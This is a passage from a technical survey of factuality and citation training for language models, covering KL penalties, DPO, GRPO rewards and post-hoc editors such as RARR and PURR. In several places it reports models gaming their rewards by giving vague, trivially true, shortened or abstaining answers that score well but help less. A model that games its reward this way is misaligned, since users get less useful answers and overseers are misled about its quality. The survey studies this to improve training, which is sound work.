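| Following instructions (IFEval, %) | 71.9 | 48.8 | 54.7 | 62.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 74.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.0 |

Training on answers rewritten with the method of Yang and colleagues recovered only about a quarter of the lost ability to follow instructions, and it halved the CRAG score. With a Llama model, it made instruction-following slightly worse than training on the reference answers did. SelfAug worked better by penalising changes in how the model predicts the words of its input, which leaves the model free to change its answers.

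Tuning for retrieval barely affected general knowledge but seriously damaged instruction-following. Huang and colleagues also found more forgetting with longer inputs. As the average input grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the tuned model's IFEval score fell from 58.2 to 50.3. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether AGREE weakened instruction-following. A system that reads whole documents could be at greater risk than AGREE, which read only five passages.

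Other differences favour AGREE. Learning to cite is mostly learning to follow a format, and self-generated answers prevented the most forgetting on IFEval, the most similar task. AGREE's passages also contain most of the facts in its training answers, so the model has few new facts to memorise. But the base model wrote only part of AGREE's training texts, not the citations or the lists of unsupported sentences.

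The results for resampling suggest changing AGREE so that the model writes new answers before each pass through the questions. With 4,500 questions, four samples each and four passes, the model would write 72,000 answers instead of 18,000. Resampling would be risky with AGREE's selection rule, which keeps the highest-scoring of four answers, because each round would push the model further toward whatever scores best. By contrast, Chen and colleagues kept every correct answer, so a model that always answers correctly has nothing more to learn.

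If the model learned each round's selection perfectly, four rounds of best-of-four would amount to choosing the best of 4⁴ = 256 samples from the base model. The bound on its KL divergence from the base model would rise from 0.64 nats after one round to 4.55 nats (ln 256 − 255/256) after four. The effect of any bias in the grounding score, such as its preference for short answers, would also grow with each round.

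Keeping every answer above a threshold would avoid this build-up. The target would remain the base model restricted to passing answers, however many rounds there were, and in the earlier four-answer example that target is 0.69 nats from the base model. But the training data would then consist mostly of easy questions, which is why Ye and colleagues rejected a fixed threshold.

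## Reinforcement and preference training with a penalty for leaving the base model

Training on well-chosen answers limits drift only indirectly, because the loss doesn't include the base model. Preference training and reinforcement learning can limit drift directly by subtracting β × KL(tuned‖base) from the reward. Most of the experiments below reward true statements rather than well-cited ones, but they are still relevant to grounded tuning because both kinds of reward measure only part of what makes an answer good.

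### The implicit penalty in preference training

The loss that DPO applies to a pair of answers comes from the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, π*(y) = π_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln[π*(y)/π_0(y)] + β × ln Z

DPO assumes that answer y_w beats answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Z cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training, q, in place of π* gives a loss that needs no separate reward:

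L = −ln σ( β × ln[q(y_w)/π_0(y_w)] − β × ln[q(y_l)/π_0(y_l)] )

At the start q equals π_0, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and a smaller β requires a larger change to reach the same loss. For σ to reach 0.9, the ratio of their probabilities has to grow ninefold if β is 1, and about 3.5 billion-fold if β is 0.1. Spread over two answers of 100 tokens each, the larger change is only about 12% per token.

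This is a looser restraint than an explicit penalty. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's gives the same loss as halving the preferred answer's and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth. In the second case, both answers become less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has ranked. The loss on a given pair also keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. A higher β slows the departure from the base model but doesn't limit it, so the length of training matters too.

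In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to make Llama models more accurate without human labels. Their method, FactTune, samples several answers to each question and ranks them by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supports. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, and the more accurate biography in each pair counts as preferred. A second version, which needs no documents, turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model, and scores the claim by the share of answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers.

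With the Wikipedia ranking, the tuned models made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, the error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The models are now dated, but two details of the method still matter for drift. Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned on all the sampled answers, good and bad, so DPO measured drift from that intermediate model, not from the base model. They also say they sampled the answers from Llama 1, so the Llama 2 models may not have learned from their own samples.

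### Learning only from the correct sentences

Preference training on whole answers can reward unsupported sentences and penalise supported ones. Suppose the preferred answer is the earlier four-sentence one about American independence, in which only the ratification date lacks support, and the rejected answer has two unsupported sentences out of four. DPO then favours the unsupported ratification sentence along with the three supported ones, and penalises the two supported sentences in the rejected answer.

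Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed those sentences from the loss. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its sentences, so they could simply leave some terms out:

L = −ln σ( β × M_w − β × M_l )

M_w is the sum of ln(q/π_0) over the correct sentences of the preferred answer, and M_l is the same sum over the incorrect sentences of the rejected answer. The loss doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the masked sentences, but it doesn't keep that probability close to the base model's either.

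They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions. For each question, they sampled 32 answers, ranked them with ANAH-v2, a model that labels false sentences, and paired the best with the worst. The table gives the percentage of correct sentences according to ANAH-v2 and the percentage of correct claims according to FActScore, which was not used in training.

| Training | ANAH-v2 (%) | FActScore (%) |
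|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |
| Mask-DPO, both answers from another model | 59.4 | 21.3 |
| Mask-DPO, preferred answers written with a document | 39.4 | 16.2 |

The model's own samples worked much better than samples from another model. The last row shows the same failure that *FLAME* had reported. The model was given a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, and after training it wrote almost three times as many false sentences as before. Citation tuning can avoid this mismatch by giving the model the same passages for both answers.

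The gain is far larger on the measure used for training. One reason may be that Gu and colleagues counted sentences with no facts as correct, which rewards vagueness. In their published example, the question is what a hei-tiki is. The untuned model describes a Māori pendant carved from greenstone. The tuned model leaves out the greenstone, describes the exact purpose as "not well-documented", and ends with a hope that the answer helps. The reference document identifies the stone and gives the pendant's purpose as a fertility symbol.

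On biographies, which were absent from the training data, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, applied to the same model, scored slightly lower at 38.0% but kept 15.9 correct claims per biography.

A sampling test suggests that tuning moved the model far from the base model. A single answer from the tuned model scored 70.7 on ANAH-v2, slightly below the 73.4 for the best of 16 base-model answers. If tuning had only had the same effect as picking the best of 16 answers, the best of 16 tuned answers should have matched the best of 256 base answers, but the tuned answers scored 89.8 and the base answers 81.0. Gu and colleagues concluded that tuning had changed the model's internal knowledge and not just its choice among answers. A general shift toward sentences that are hard to fault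 could produce the same gap.

They also tested mathematics, science and programming. Scores rose on two tests and fell on three, with the largest fall on MATH, from 52.7 to 47.7. They did not report tests of instruction-following or of how useful people or judges found the answers, which are the tests where a vaguer style would be most likely to lower scores.

### GRPO step by step

Reinforcement learning makes the penalty explicit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning, and most recent work on factuality uses it. One update goes as follows:

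1. Sample a group of answers to a question from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it for the others. Stop rewarding a token's change once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction.
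5. Subtract β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the base model.

Suppose two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two good answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the penalty has any effect.

Steps 4 and 5 restrain different things. The limit in step 4 applies to a single update, and many small updates in the same direction can still take the model far away. The penalty measures the total distance from the base model. For an answer y sampled from the current model q, the estimate is

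x − ln x − 1, where x = π_0(y)/q(y)

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Because x averages to 1 over answers sampled from q, its expected value is the average of ln[q(y)/π_0(y)], which is KL(q‖π_0).

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of β. The division doubles the weight of a 0-or-1 reward when half the answers succeed, and triples it when one in eight succeeds. A given β therefore restrains the model less than it would in the formula for the penalised optimum, by an amount that varies from question to question.

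### A reward for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues combined GRPO with a reward they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They took real user requests that call for facts and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a search component picks the eight most relevant chunks of those pages for each answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against those chunks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

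The checker's prompt accepts information that the pages don't mention, as long as they don't contradict it, which is a much weaker requirement than grounding. The sentence about ratification in the independence example would pass because the passage on the treaty doesn't mention ratification. "I don't know" also scores 1, so a model can raise its reward by admitting ignorance.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which answered from memory. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and for short answers it is the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval is the win rate described earlier, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

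| Training | Hallucination, long answers (%) | Hallucination, short answers (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The model improved mainly by leaving things out. Its biographies lost more than half of their claims but almost none of the correct ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the underlying knowledge.

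VeriScore, the graded reward, gave almost the same reduction in long answers but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to write high-level statements that are trivially true. The comparison may put VeriScore at a disadvantage, because they describe the reward as a check of claims, without the relevance term that had kept the win rate above 50% in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The drop was also much smaller for Qwen3-4B, from 41.7 to 38.4.

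They tried three rewards between the two designs: VeriScore cut off at 0.5 to give a yes or no, VeriScore counting only contradicted claims as errors, and a 0-to-10 rating of the whole answer. All three made the answers less useful. Evidently, neither a yes-or-no reward nor a judgment of the whole answer is enough by itself.

Chen and colleagues stopped a run if its score on any of the general tests fell by more than 10%, then reported results on the same tests. A run that would have done more harm with further training therefore looks safer than it is. The VeriScore run ended after 1,000 steps, while the others usually lasted 2,000. The rule didn't cap the reported losses at 10%, since the VeriScore run's AlpacaEval score fell by 23% in relative terms. But the scores only show what Binary RAR does when someone monitors these particular abilities and stops training in time. Tests that weren't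 used to decide when to stop would measure drift more fairly.

### What happens when the penalty is weak

A binary reward that requires every claim to be right favours short answers even more than a reward that averages over claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with ten claims passes 60% of the time. The averaged reward would have an expected value of 0.95 for both. Under the binary reward, every extra claim that might be wrong lowers the chance of passing, so the reward alone does not encourage the model to say anything.

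Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they varied β. At 0.001 the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with few errors, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped. At 0.003 its answers stayed informative. They don't name the model in this comparison, but it was probably Qwen3-4B. In their main runs they used 0.003 for that model, but 0.001 worked for the larger Qwen3-8B, so a value that is safe for one model evidently isn't always safe for another, even within the same family.

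The theory of the penalised optimum doesn't predict this difference. At either setting, the optimal model almost never gives a failing answer and keeps long and short passing answers in their original proportions. The more likely explanation is the kind of collapse that Dymetman demonstrated, in which a real model learns to repeat one safe answer. If the base model gives each token a probability of 0.8, as assumed earlier, a model that always gives one particular 100-token answer is about 22 nats from the base. The penalty is then about 0.02 of reward when β is 0.001 and 0.07 when it is 0.003. The collapse increases the penalised reward only if it raises the pass rate by more than about 2 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second.

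### A rerun with different results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo and colleagues trained several models with both rewards and found much smaller gains. The table shows their combined score for accuracy and detail (described earlier), averaged over five sets of questions. The last column shows their own method.

| Model | Before | VeriScore | Binary RAR | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
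| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The combined score partly hides a gain in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR raised the share of supported claims from 60.2% to 62.7%, while the coverage score for its answers fell from 79.4 to 76.2. The rerun's results for biographies are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Chen and colleagues reported that wrong claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in the rerun the share of supported claims fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

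Different training questions, a different penalty or a shorter run could each explain the gap. The Llama result is also odd because the model's score improved by making more supported claims, which Binary RAR does not reward. The share of its claims that were supported barely changed. Until someone repeats the original setup exactly, the large reduction in errors looks specific to one configuration.

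Luo and colleagues' own method starts with supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. The model reasons before it answers, and a checker labels each step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edits the model's original answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps while keeping the structure and style. The model trains on its own reasoning, the labels and the edited answer. In a check of 1,000 edited answers, the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96%, so the editing added little new content.

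Smaller models went through a second stage, in which the small model, as the student, writes answers and training reduces KL(student‖teacher), with a larger tuned model as the teacher. The formula resembles the penalty for drifting from the base model, but it pulls the student toward the teacher and away from its own base. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6, but the full method also shortened its answers by 63%.

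They also tested the method with retrieved evidence in the input, which is closer to the setting of grounded tuning. On biographies, evidence alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 84.4. Adding both stages of tuning raised it to 88.2, so factuality training has much less left to fix when the model has good documents.

### Putting the base model's knowledge in the reward

KL divergence treats a change of wording and a change of fact alike. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve only the facts. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They turned the important claims that passed into a checklist, with about 11 items per question for a 14-billion-parameter model.

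The reward has three main parts. The first is the share of all checklist items that the new answer gets right, and the second is the share it gets right among the items it covers. An answer that matches six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three scores 0.6 on the first and 6/7, or 0.86, on the second. The third part is the average score from a small model trained to recognise which of the base model's claims are true. This part covers statements outside the checklist and doesn't require a search.

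The table shows why both the checklist and the truth score were necessary. The model is a raw pretrained Qwen2.5-14B. Coverage and precision are measured on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and the win rate is against the untuned model.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | Coverage | Precision | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 0.61 | 0.69 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 95.0 |
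| Truth score only | 69.6 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 94.6 |

Rewarding only truth produced the most accurate claims but the worst answers, much as precision rewards had done elsewhere. The checklist gave the model an incentive to write more. The high win rates are less impressive than they seem because a raw pretrained model is easy to beat. On the instruction-tuned version, FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0% and coverage on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

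The main runs used no KL penalty. Li and colleagues considered the usual penalty unsuitable for training that starts from a raw model, because such a model has no good answering style to preserve. They relied instead on a model of human preferences and a limit on length. For the instruction-tuned version, they replaced the preference model with a KL penalty.

A similar checklist could address a weakness in grounded tuning, which is that an answer can get a perfect grounding score while leaving out supported facts. The base model would answer with the retrieved passages in its input, and the sentences in its answer that the passages support would form the list. In the independence example, the list would hold the vote, the Declaration and the treaty. An answer that kept only the vote would still get a perfect grounding score, but it would cover only a third of the list. Rewarding coverage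 of the list would allow any wording. It would not encourage the model to include facts from the passages that the base model never mentions, unless another term rewarded them.

### Whether the penalty or the sampling does the work

All the reinforcement learning runs here also sample from the current model, and this, rather than the penalty, could be why they preserve other abilities. *Retaining by Doing* supports this explanation, because adding the penalty did little to reduce forgetting there. Binary RAR's results are consistent with it for unrelated skills, since Qwen3-8B's reasoning and programming scores barely changed with either reward, even though the two rewards affected answer quality very differently.

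But forgetting is only one kind of drift. *Retaining by Doing* rewarded correct answers to mathematics or knowledge questions, and a model can't earn that reward by being vague. Under a factuality reward, many poor answers score perfectly, and sampling from the current model does not exclude them. In Binary RAR, changing β determined whether the answers were useful, while the sampling stayed the same.

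Other safeguards exist, and the penalty is not always enough. Li and colleagues did without it by rewarding coverage and human preference, and the VeriScore run lost quality even with the penalty. The penalty seems most valuable when the reward has a known gap that nobody has managed to close, and grounding scores have several such gaps.

### Rewards for citations

*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026) applies the same training to citations. Pandya trained six small models to answer in English and Hindi with numbered citations, using supervised fine-tuning and then 500 steps of GRPO. The reward adds points for correct citations and factual consistency and subtracts them for wrong citations, most heavily for citing a passage number that doesn't exist.

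β was 0.04, much higher than in Binary RAR, although the rewards were also on a larger scale. The penalty measured distance from the fine-tuned model, which could already cite. This avoids penalising the citation marks themselves, but it leaves any drift from the earlier fine-tuning in place. Pandya tracked KL during the GRPO stage, and that figure likewise starts from the fine-tuned model. GRPO improved the results only marginally. Fine-tuning had already brought the measured hallucination rate to zero for some of the models, so there was little left to gain on that measure.

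Other designs restrain the model through the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with

R = (1 − α) × R_0 + α × R_0 × R_c

where R_0 is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and R_c scores the cited evidence from 0 to 1. With α at 0.3, a wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are, a correct one without evidence earns 0.7, and a correct one with the best evidence earns 1. This blocks the trick of returning a well-cited passage that doesn't answer the question, but it requires a reference answer for every question. *GenProve* (2026) goes further and compares both the sentences and their sources with a reference answer. That protects content, but it draws the model toward the reference writer's text instead of its own.

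*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids most of the problem by narrowing the task. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the paper that a given passage should cite, using GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward for the final choice alone. The model searches for papers and selects one but never rewrites the passage, so the passage's wording and facts can't drift.

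## Correcting or citing an answer after it is written

Editing a finished answer can't make the model drift, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The same editor can also work on text from any model, including one available only through an interface. But an editor can drop a correct sentence, change the style or replace the answer with a different one, so researchers measure how much of the original answer remains as well as how much of the edited answer the sources support.

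### How RARR edits a text

RARR needs no training of its own. It combines a search engine and a relevance model with three prompts for PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. It works through a finished passage as follows:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. Gao and colleagues ran this step three times and pooled the questions.
2. Google Search finds five web pages for each question. The relevance model scores every run of four sentences on those pages, and RARR keeps the best one as evidence.
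3. PaLM works out how the passage would answer the question and how the evidence would answer it, then decides whether the two agree. If they do, the passage stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM first names the words at fault and then rewrites the passage, changing as little else as it can.
5. RARR rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original passage.
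6. At the end, RARR attaches an evidence report, which contains the five or fewer snippets that together best cover the questions.

Each edit starts from the passage as the previous edit left it. In a passage longer than 100 characters, the 50-character limit is the stricter of the two. That limit applies to each edit separately, so several small edits can still add up to a large change.

In the answer about American independence, only the ratification date lacks support. A search for "When did Congress ratify the Treaty of Paris?" should find a page that gives the date. Since that date matches the one in the answer, RARR would leave the sentence unchanged and add the page to its report. If the search found nothing about ratification, RARR would probably leave the sentence in the answer without support, because it tends to keep claims that it can't attribute.

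RARR searches with questions because searching with the passage's own sentences tends to find pages that repeat them. When a passage said that California produces the most peaches, searching for that sentence turned up an article with the same claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article that said South Carolina had overtaken California. The automatic scores barely reflected this advantage (68.1 for questions and 67.8 for sentences on Natural Questions), since a page that repeats an outdated claim still counts as support for it.

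### Scoring an edit

Gao and colleagues scored each revision on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of the revised text's sentences that the evidence report fully supports, as judged by human annotators. For an original text x and a revision y, preservation is

Pres(x, y) = Intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y)/length(x), 0)

Intent is 1 if the annotators find that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the edit distance in characters. The first factor penalizes small edits that change the point of the text, and the second penalizes needless rewording.

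One test passage, 131 characters long, names the head of India's 7th central pay commission and says the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. The evidence dates the report to 2015. RARR changed one digit, so the second factor in the preservation score is 1 − 1/131, or 0.99. An older editor, EFEC, cut the passage to a single sentence about the commission's creation in 2014. That took 72 character edits, so the second factor is 1 − 72/131, or 0.45. But the annotators found that the intent was lost, so the preservation score is 0, even though the shortened text got full marks for attribution.

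A single score combines the two measures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × Attr × Pres/(Attr + Pres)

On passages that PaLM wrote in answer to Natural Questions, RARR scored 43.4% on attribution and 83.1% on preservation. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so RARR's F1 was 2 × 43.4 × 83.1/(43.4 + 83.1) = 57.0. EFEC scored higher on attribution, at 48.3%, but only 10.4% on preservation. Its F1 was 17.1, because the harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

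The table shows attribution, preservation and F1 on three sets of 150 passages. The first row isn't in the RARR paper. It follows from the formula if RARR's evidence report is attached to the unedited text.

| Editor | Natural Questions | StrategyQA (reasoning) | QReCC (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 / 100 / 52.3 | 24.5 / 100 / 39.4 | 13.2 / 100 / 23.3 |
| RARR | 43.4 / 83.1 / 57.0 | 31.5 / 84.6 / 45.9 | 28.3 / 78.1 / 41.5 |
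| EFEC | 48.3 / 10.4 / 17.1 | 51.7 / 3.8 / 7.1 | 48.7 / 23.7 / 31.9 |
| LaMDA | 30.4 / 21.1 / 24.9 | 27.0 / 33.7 / 30.0 | 27.1 / 12.0 / 16.6 |

An editor that changes nothing scores 52.3 on Natural Questions, so RARR's edits add less than 5 points there. They add 18 points on the conversations, where the original answers had the least support. The combined score therefore favours editors that change little, which suits some uses better than others. Gao and colleagues noted that when a chatbot has many acceptable replies, it might be reasonable to give up some preservation for better attribution.

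### Why the older editors changed so much

EFEC comes from *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020), which aims to correct single claims. The paper requires a correction to be intelligible, be supported by the evidence, and address the actual error. It illustrates the third requirement with the claim "France is in South America". Rewriting this as "France is a republic" would pass any support check, but the right correction is that France is in Europe. Replacing a whole answer with a retrieved document would likewise pass a support check without correcting the answer's errors.

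One study used data with many claims paired with evidence but few corrections. It trained a small model, T5, to restore hidden words in each claim using the evidence. To correct a new claim, a second component hides the words that seem responsible for the disagreement with the evidence, and T5 fills the gaps from the evidence. Human raters found that this corrected 24% of claims. A version trained on real corrections and given ideal evidence corrected 69%.

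Gao and colleagues tested a version trained on real corrections. It often compressed a whole passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, probably because all its training examples were single sentences. They expected training on longer texts to help a lot. The compression also explains the version's high attribution, since one sentence is easier to support than four.

LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, drafts a reply, writes search queries about it, and then writes a new reply that takes the results into account (*LaMDA*, 2022). It learned the last two steps from crowdworkers who researched its claims and rewrote its statements, so its revision step did require training.

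In one published conversation, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft says her work inspired Miró, which is nearly impossible because her first solo exhibitions came after his active years. The final reply drops the claim and instead mentions, with a link to a museum page, that she practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. This is a good conversational reply, but it doesn't correct anything in the draft, and it also drops the draft's harmless opinion that her later work is better.

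Gao and colleagues used LaMDA as an editor by giving it the passage in place of its own draft. For passages that didn't come from a conversation, they added an invented user request, "Tell me something interesting." LaMDA tended to change both the style and the content. They cautioned that LaMDA had never been optimised to preserve the original text, so its low scores mostly reflect its different purpose.

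### What minimal editing misses

To see how much editing was needed, Gao and colleagues corrected 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged every sentence to have support. The edited passages scored 88% for preservation, which with full attribution gives an F1 of 93.6. RARR changed about as much text (roughly 10% by edit distance) but reached only 43.4% attribution. It often lacked the right evidence, especially for abstract or obvious statements, and this was probably its main weakness, rather than the size of its edits. A web search for "Video games require electricity", for instance, mostly finds pages on related topics.

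The agreement check in step 3 prevents unnecessary edits. Without it, PaLM edited the passage in response to every snippet. On Natural Questions, preservation, measured by edit distance, fell from 89.6% to 82.6%, and attribution, measured with an entailment model, fell from 54.9% to 50.6%. In one passage, ocean currents had carried a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved page described ballast water from ships as a major route for invasive marine species in general and didn't mention the starfish, but PaLM replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water". On StrategyQA, the extra edits raised attribution slightly, from 45.1% to 46.9%, and the combined score stayed the same.

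A minimal edit can also leave a text that contradicts itself. One StrategyQA question is whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five on his fingers. The original answer was that he needs only one hand because he has five fingers. RARR found an article saying he has four fingers and changed the 5 to a 4, but left the conclusion that one hand is enough. That conclusion is wrong, and it no longer follows from the number of fingers given.

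RARR checks each question against the passage separately and has no step for checking whether later sentences still follow from the corrected one. This reduces accuracy when the edited text is used to answer an original question that depends on a chain of reasoning. On StrategyQA, which has such questions, all the editors lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%, though Gao and colleagues suspected that misleading search results were another cause. On Natural Questions, PaLM extracted the right short answer about 5% more often from RARR's revisions than from the original passages.

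A reasoning chain may therefore need a larger edit than the preservation score rewards. Repairing the Homer Simpson answer means reversing its conclusion, which annotators could count as a change of intent. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes the case that best suits this kind of editing, an answer whose only fault is an unsupported modifier.

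### Training a small editor on deliberate errors

RARR calls a model with 540 billion parameters many times for each passage, which takes about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's AI chips. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, trained a much smaller editor. They needed pairs of faulty and corrected texts, and made them by working backward from the correct version:

1. Search the web for a question, such as who will coach the Detroit Lions, and keep up to four relevant passages.
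2. Have a large language model summarise the passages. The summary serves as the correct text.
3. Have the same model add errors to the summary. In the Detroit Lions example, it turned the head coach into an assistant coach and 23 years of experience into 19.
4. Train the small editor to recover the original summary from the corrupted one and the passages.

The third step prompts for the kinds of error that language models make, including wrong names, dates and quantities, and swapped roles. One corrupted summary credits each of two researchers with the other's work on nervous laughter. If a question had fewer than four relevant passages, less relevant ones filled the gap, which taught the editor to ignore poor evidence. The set of about 6,000 examples cost roughly $250.

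This training also teaches the editor to copy everything except the errors, because most of the text in each pair is the same in both versions. EFEC had also been trained to reproduce the rest of the claim, but on one sentence at a time.

The table lists post-edit attribution, preservation and F1. These scores use an entailment model and edit distance, without human judgement of intent, so they are higher than the earlier scores and not comparable with them.

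| Editor | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 63.9 / 39.6 / 48.5 | 58.2 / 31.0 / 40.4 | 47.2 / 39.0 / 42.7 |
| RARR | 53.8 / 89.6 / 67.2 | 44.6 / 89.9 / 59.6 | 28.7 / 80.1 / 42.2 |
| PURR | 59.8 / 91.0 / 72.2 | 47.1 / 92.0 / 62.3 | 33.0 / 85.8 / 47.7 |

PURR supported more sentences than RARR and changed less text, taking about 2 seconds per passage on a single graphics card. On Natural Questions, it never lowered the attribution of a passage that was already almost fully supported, even though every training pair contained errors, which could have taught it to make unnecessary corrections. However, PURR's evaluation didn't judge whether edits preserved the passage's intent. This can matter a lot, since EFEC's preservation score on Natural Questions falls from 39% by edit distance alone to about 10% when intent is included. PURR should lose less because its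 edits are much smaller, but nobody measured how much.

Chen and colleagues also examined 20 passages that still had little support after editing. In 45% of them, the search had missed the best evidence, and in another 35%, the questions hadn't covered all the claims. The editor was at fault in only 5%, so a better editor would have fixed few of these cases.

*FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps RARR's sequence of questions, searches, checks and edits, but first samples several answers to the same question and corrects only those that look uncertain. Because a corrected answer repeats most of the old one, the system proposes stretches of the existing text as the next words, and the model verifies several words at once instead of writing them one by one. If an edit changes the answer, the system repeats any later checks it had already run on the old version. Together with other savings,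 reusing text in this way raised throughput by 55% for short answers and 22% for long ones without altering the results.

### Gentler repairs remove fewer errors

RARR usually keeps a claim that it can't support. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of dealing with such claims. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked every unsupported passage. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. A language model then scored each claim in those answers against the source, and every claim with a support score below 0.5 went to repair:

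- Deletion removes the claim.
- Extraction replaces it with a matching fragment of the source, or deletes it if no fragment passes a second check.
- Rewriting has a language model reword the claim, and falls back on extraction and then deletion if the new version fails the check.

One claim is that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source gives the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removes both details, while extraction and rewriting remove only the date.

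Three language models judged whether the repaired answers still contained anything unsupported. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the differences that Mulakkayala and colleagues report.

| Repair | Text kept (%) | Faulty, judged by Qwen (%) | Faulty, judged by Llama (%) | Faulty, judged by Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Deletion | 64.3 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
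| Extraction | 74.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting | 80.1 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

By all three judges' ratings, the more text a repair keeps, the fewer answers it fixes. This is partly because an answer counts as faulty if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain one. The judges' estimates of the size of this effect also differ so much that only the order of the repairs is informative. Before any repair, the judges rated as faulty between 74% and 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean.

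The measure of text kept also misses changes in meaning. In one example, extraction replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's classy ambiance with a source sentence about its overwhelming menu. The result is grounded and about as long as before, but it makes a different point. RARR's intent score is designed to detect this kind of substitution, and this study had no equivalent.

The system also edited answers that needed no repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues report that the detector wrongly flagged 176 answers annotated as clean. The system edited 83.5% of these and left the other 1,581 clean answers unchanged, so it edited about 8% of all clean answers. The second check did little to protect the wrongly flagged answers. Among the claims it sent to repair that could be matched with the human annotations, only 40% were actually unsupported. In the wrongly flagged answers, deletion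 removed a quarter of the text on average, and rewriting removed a tenth.

### When the checker is wrong

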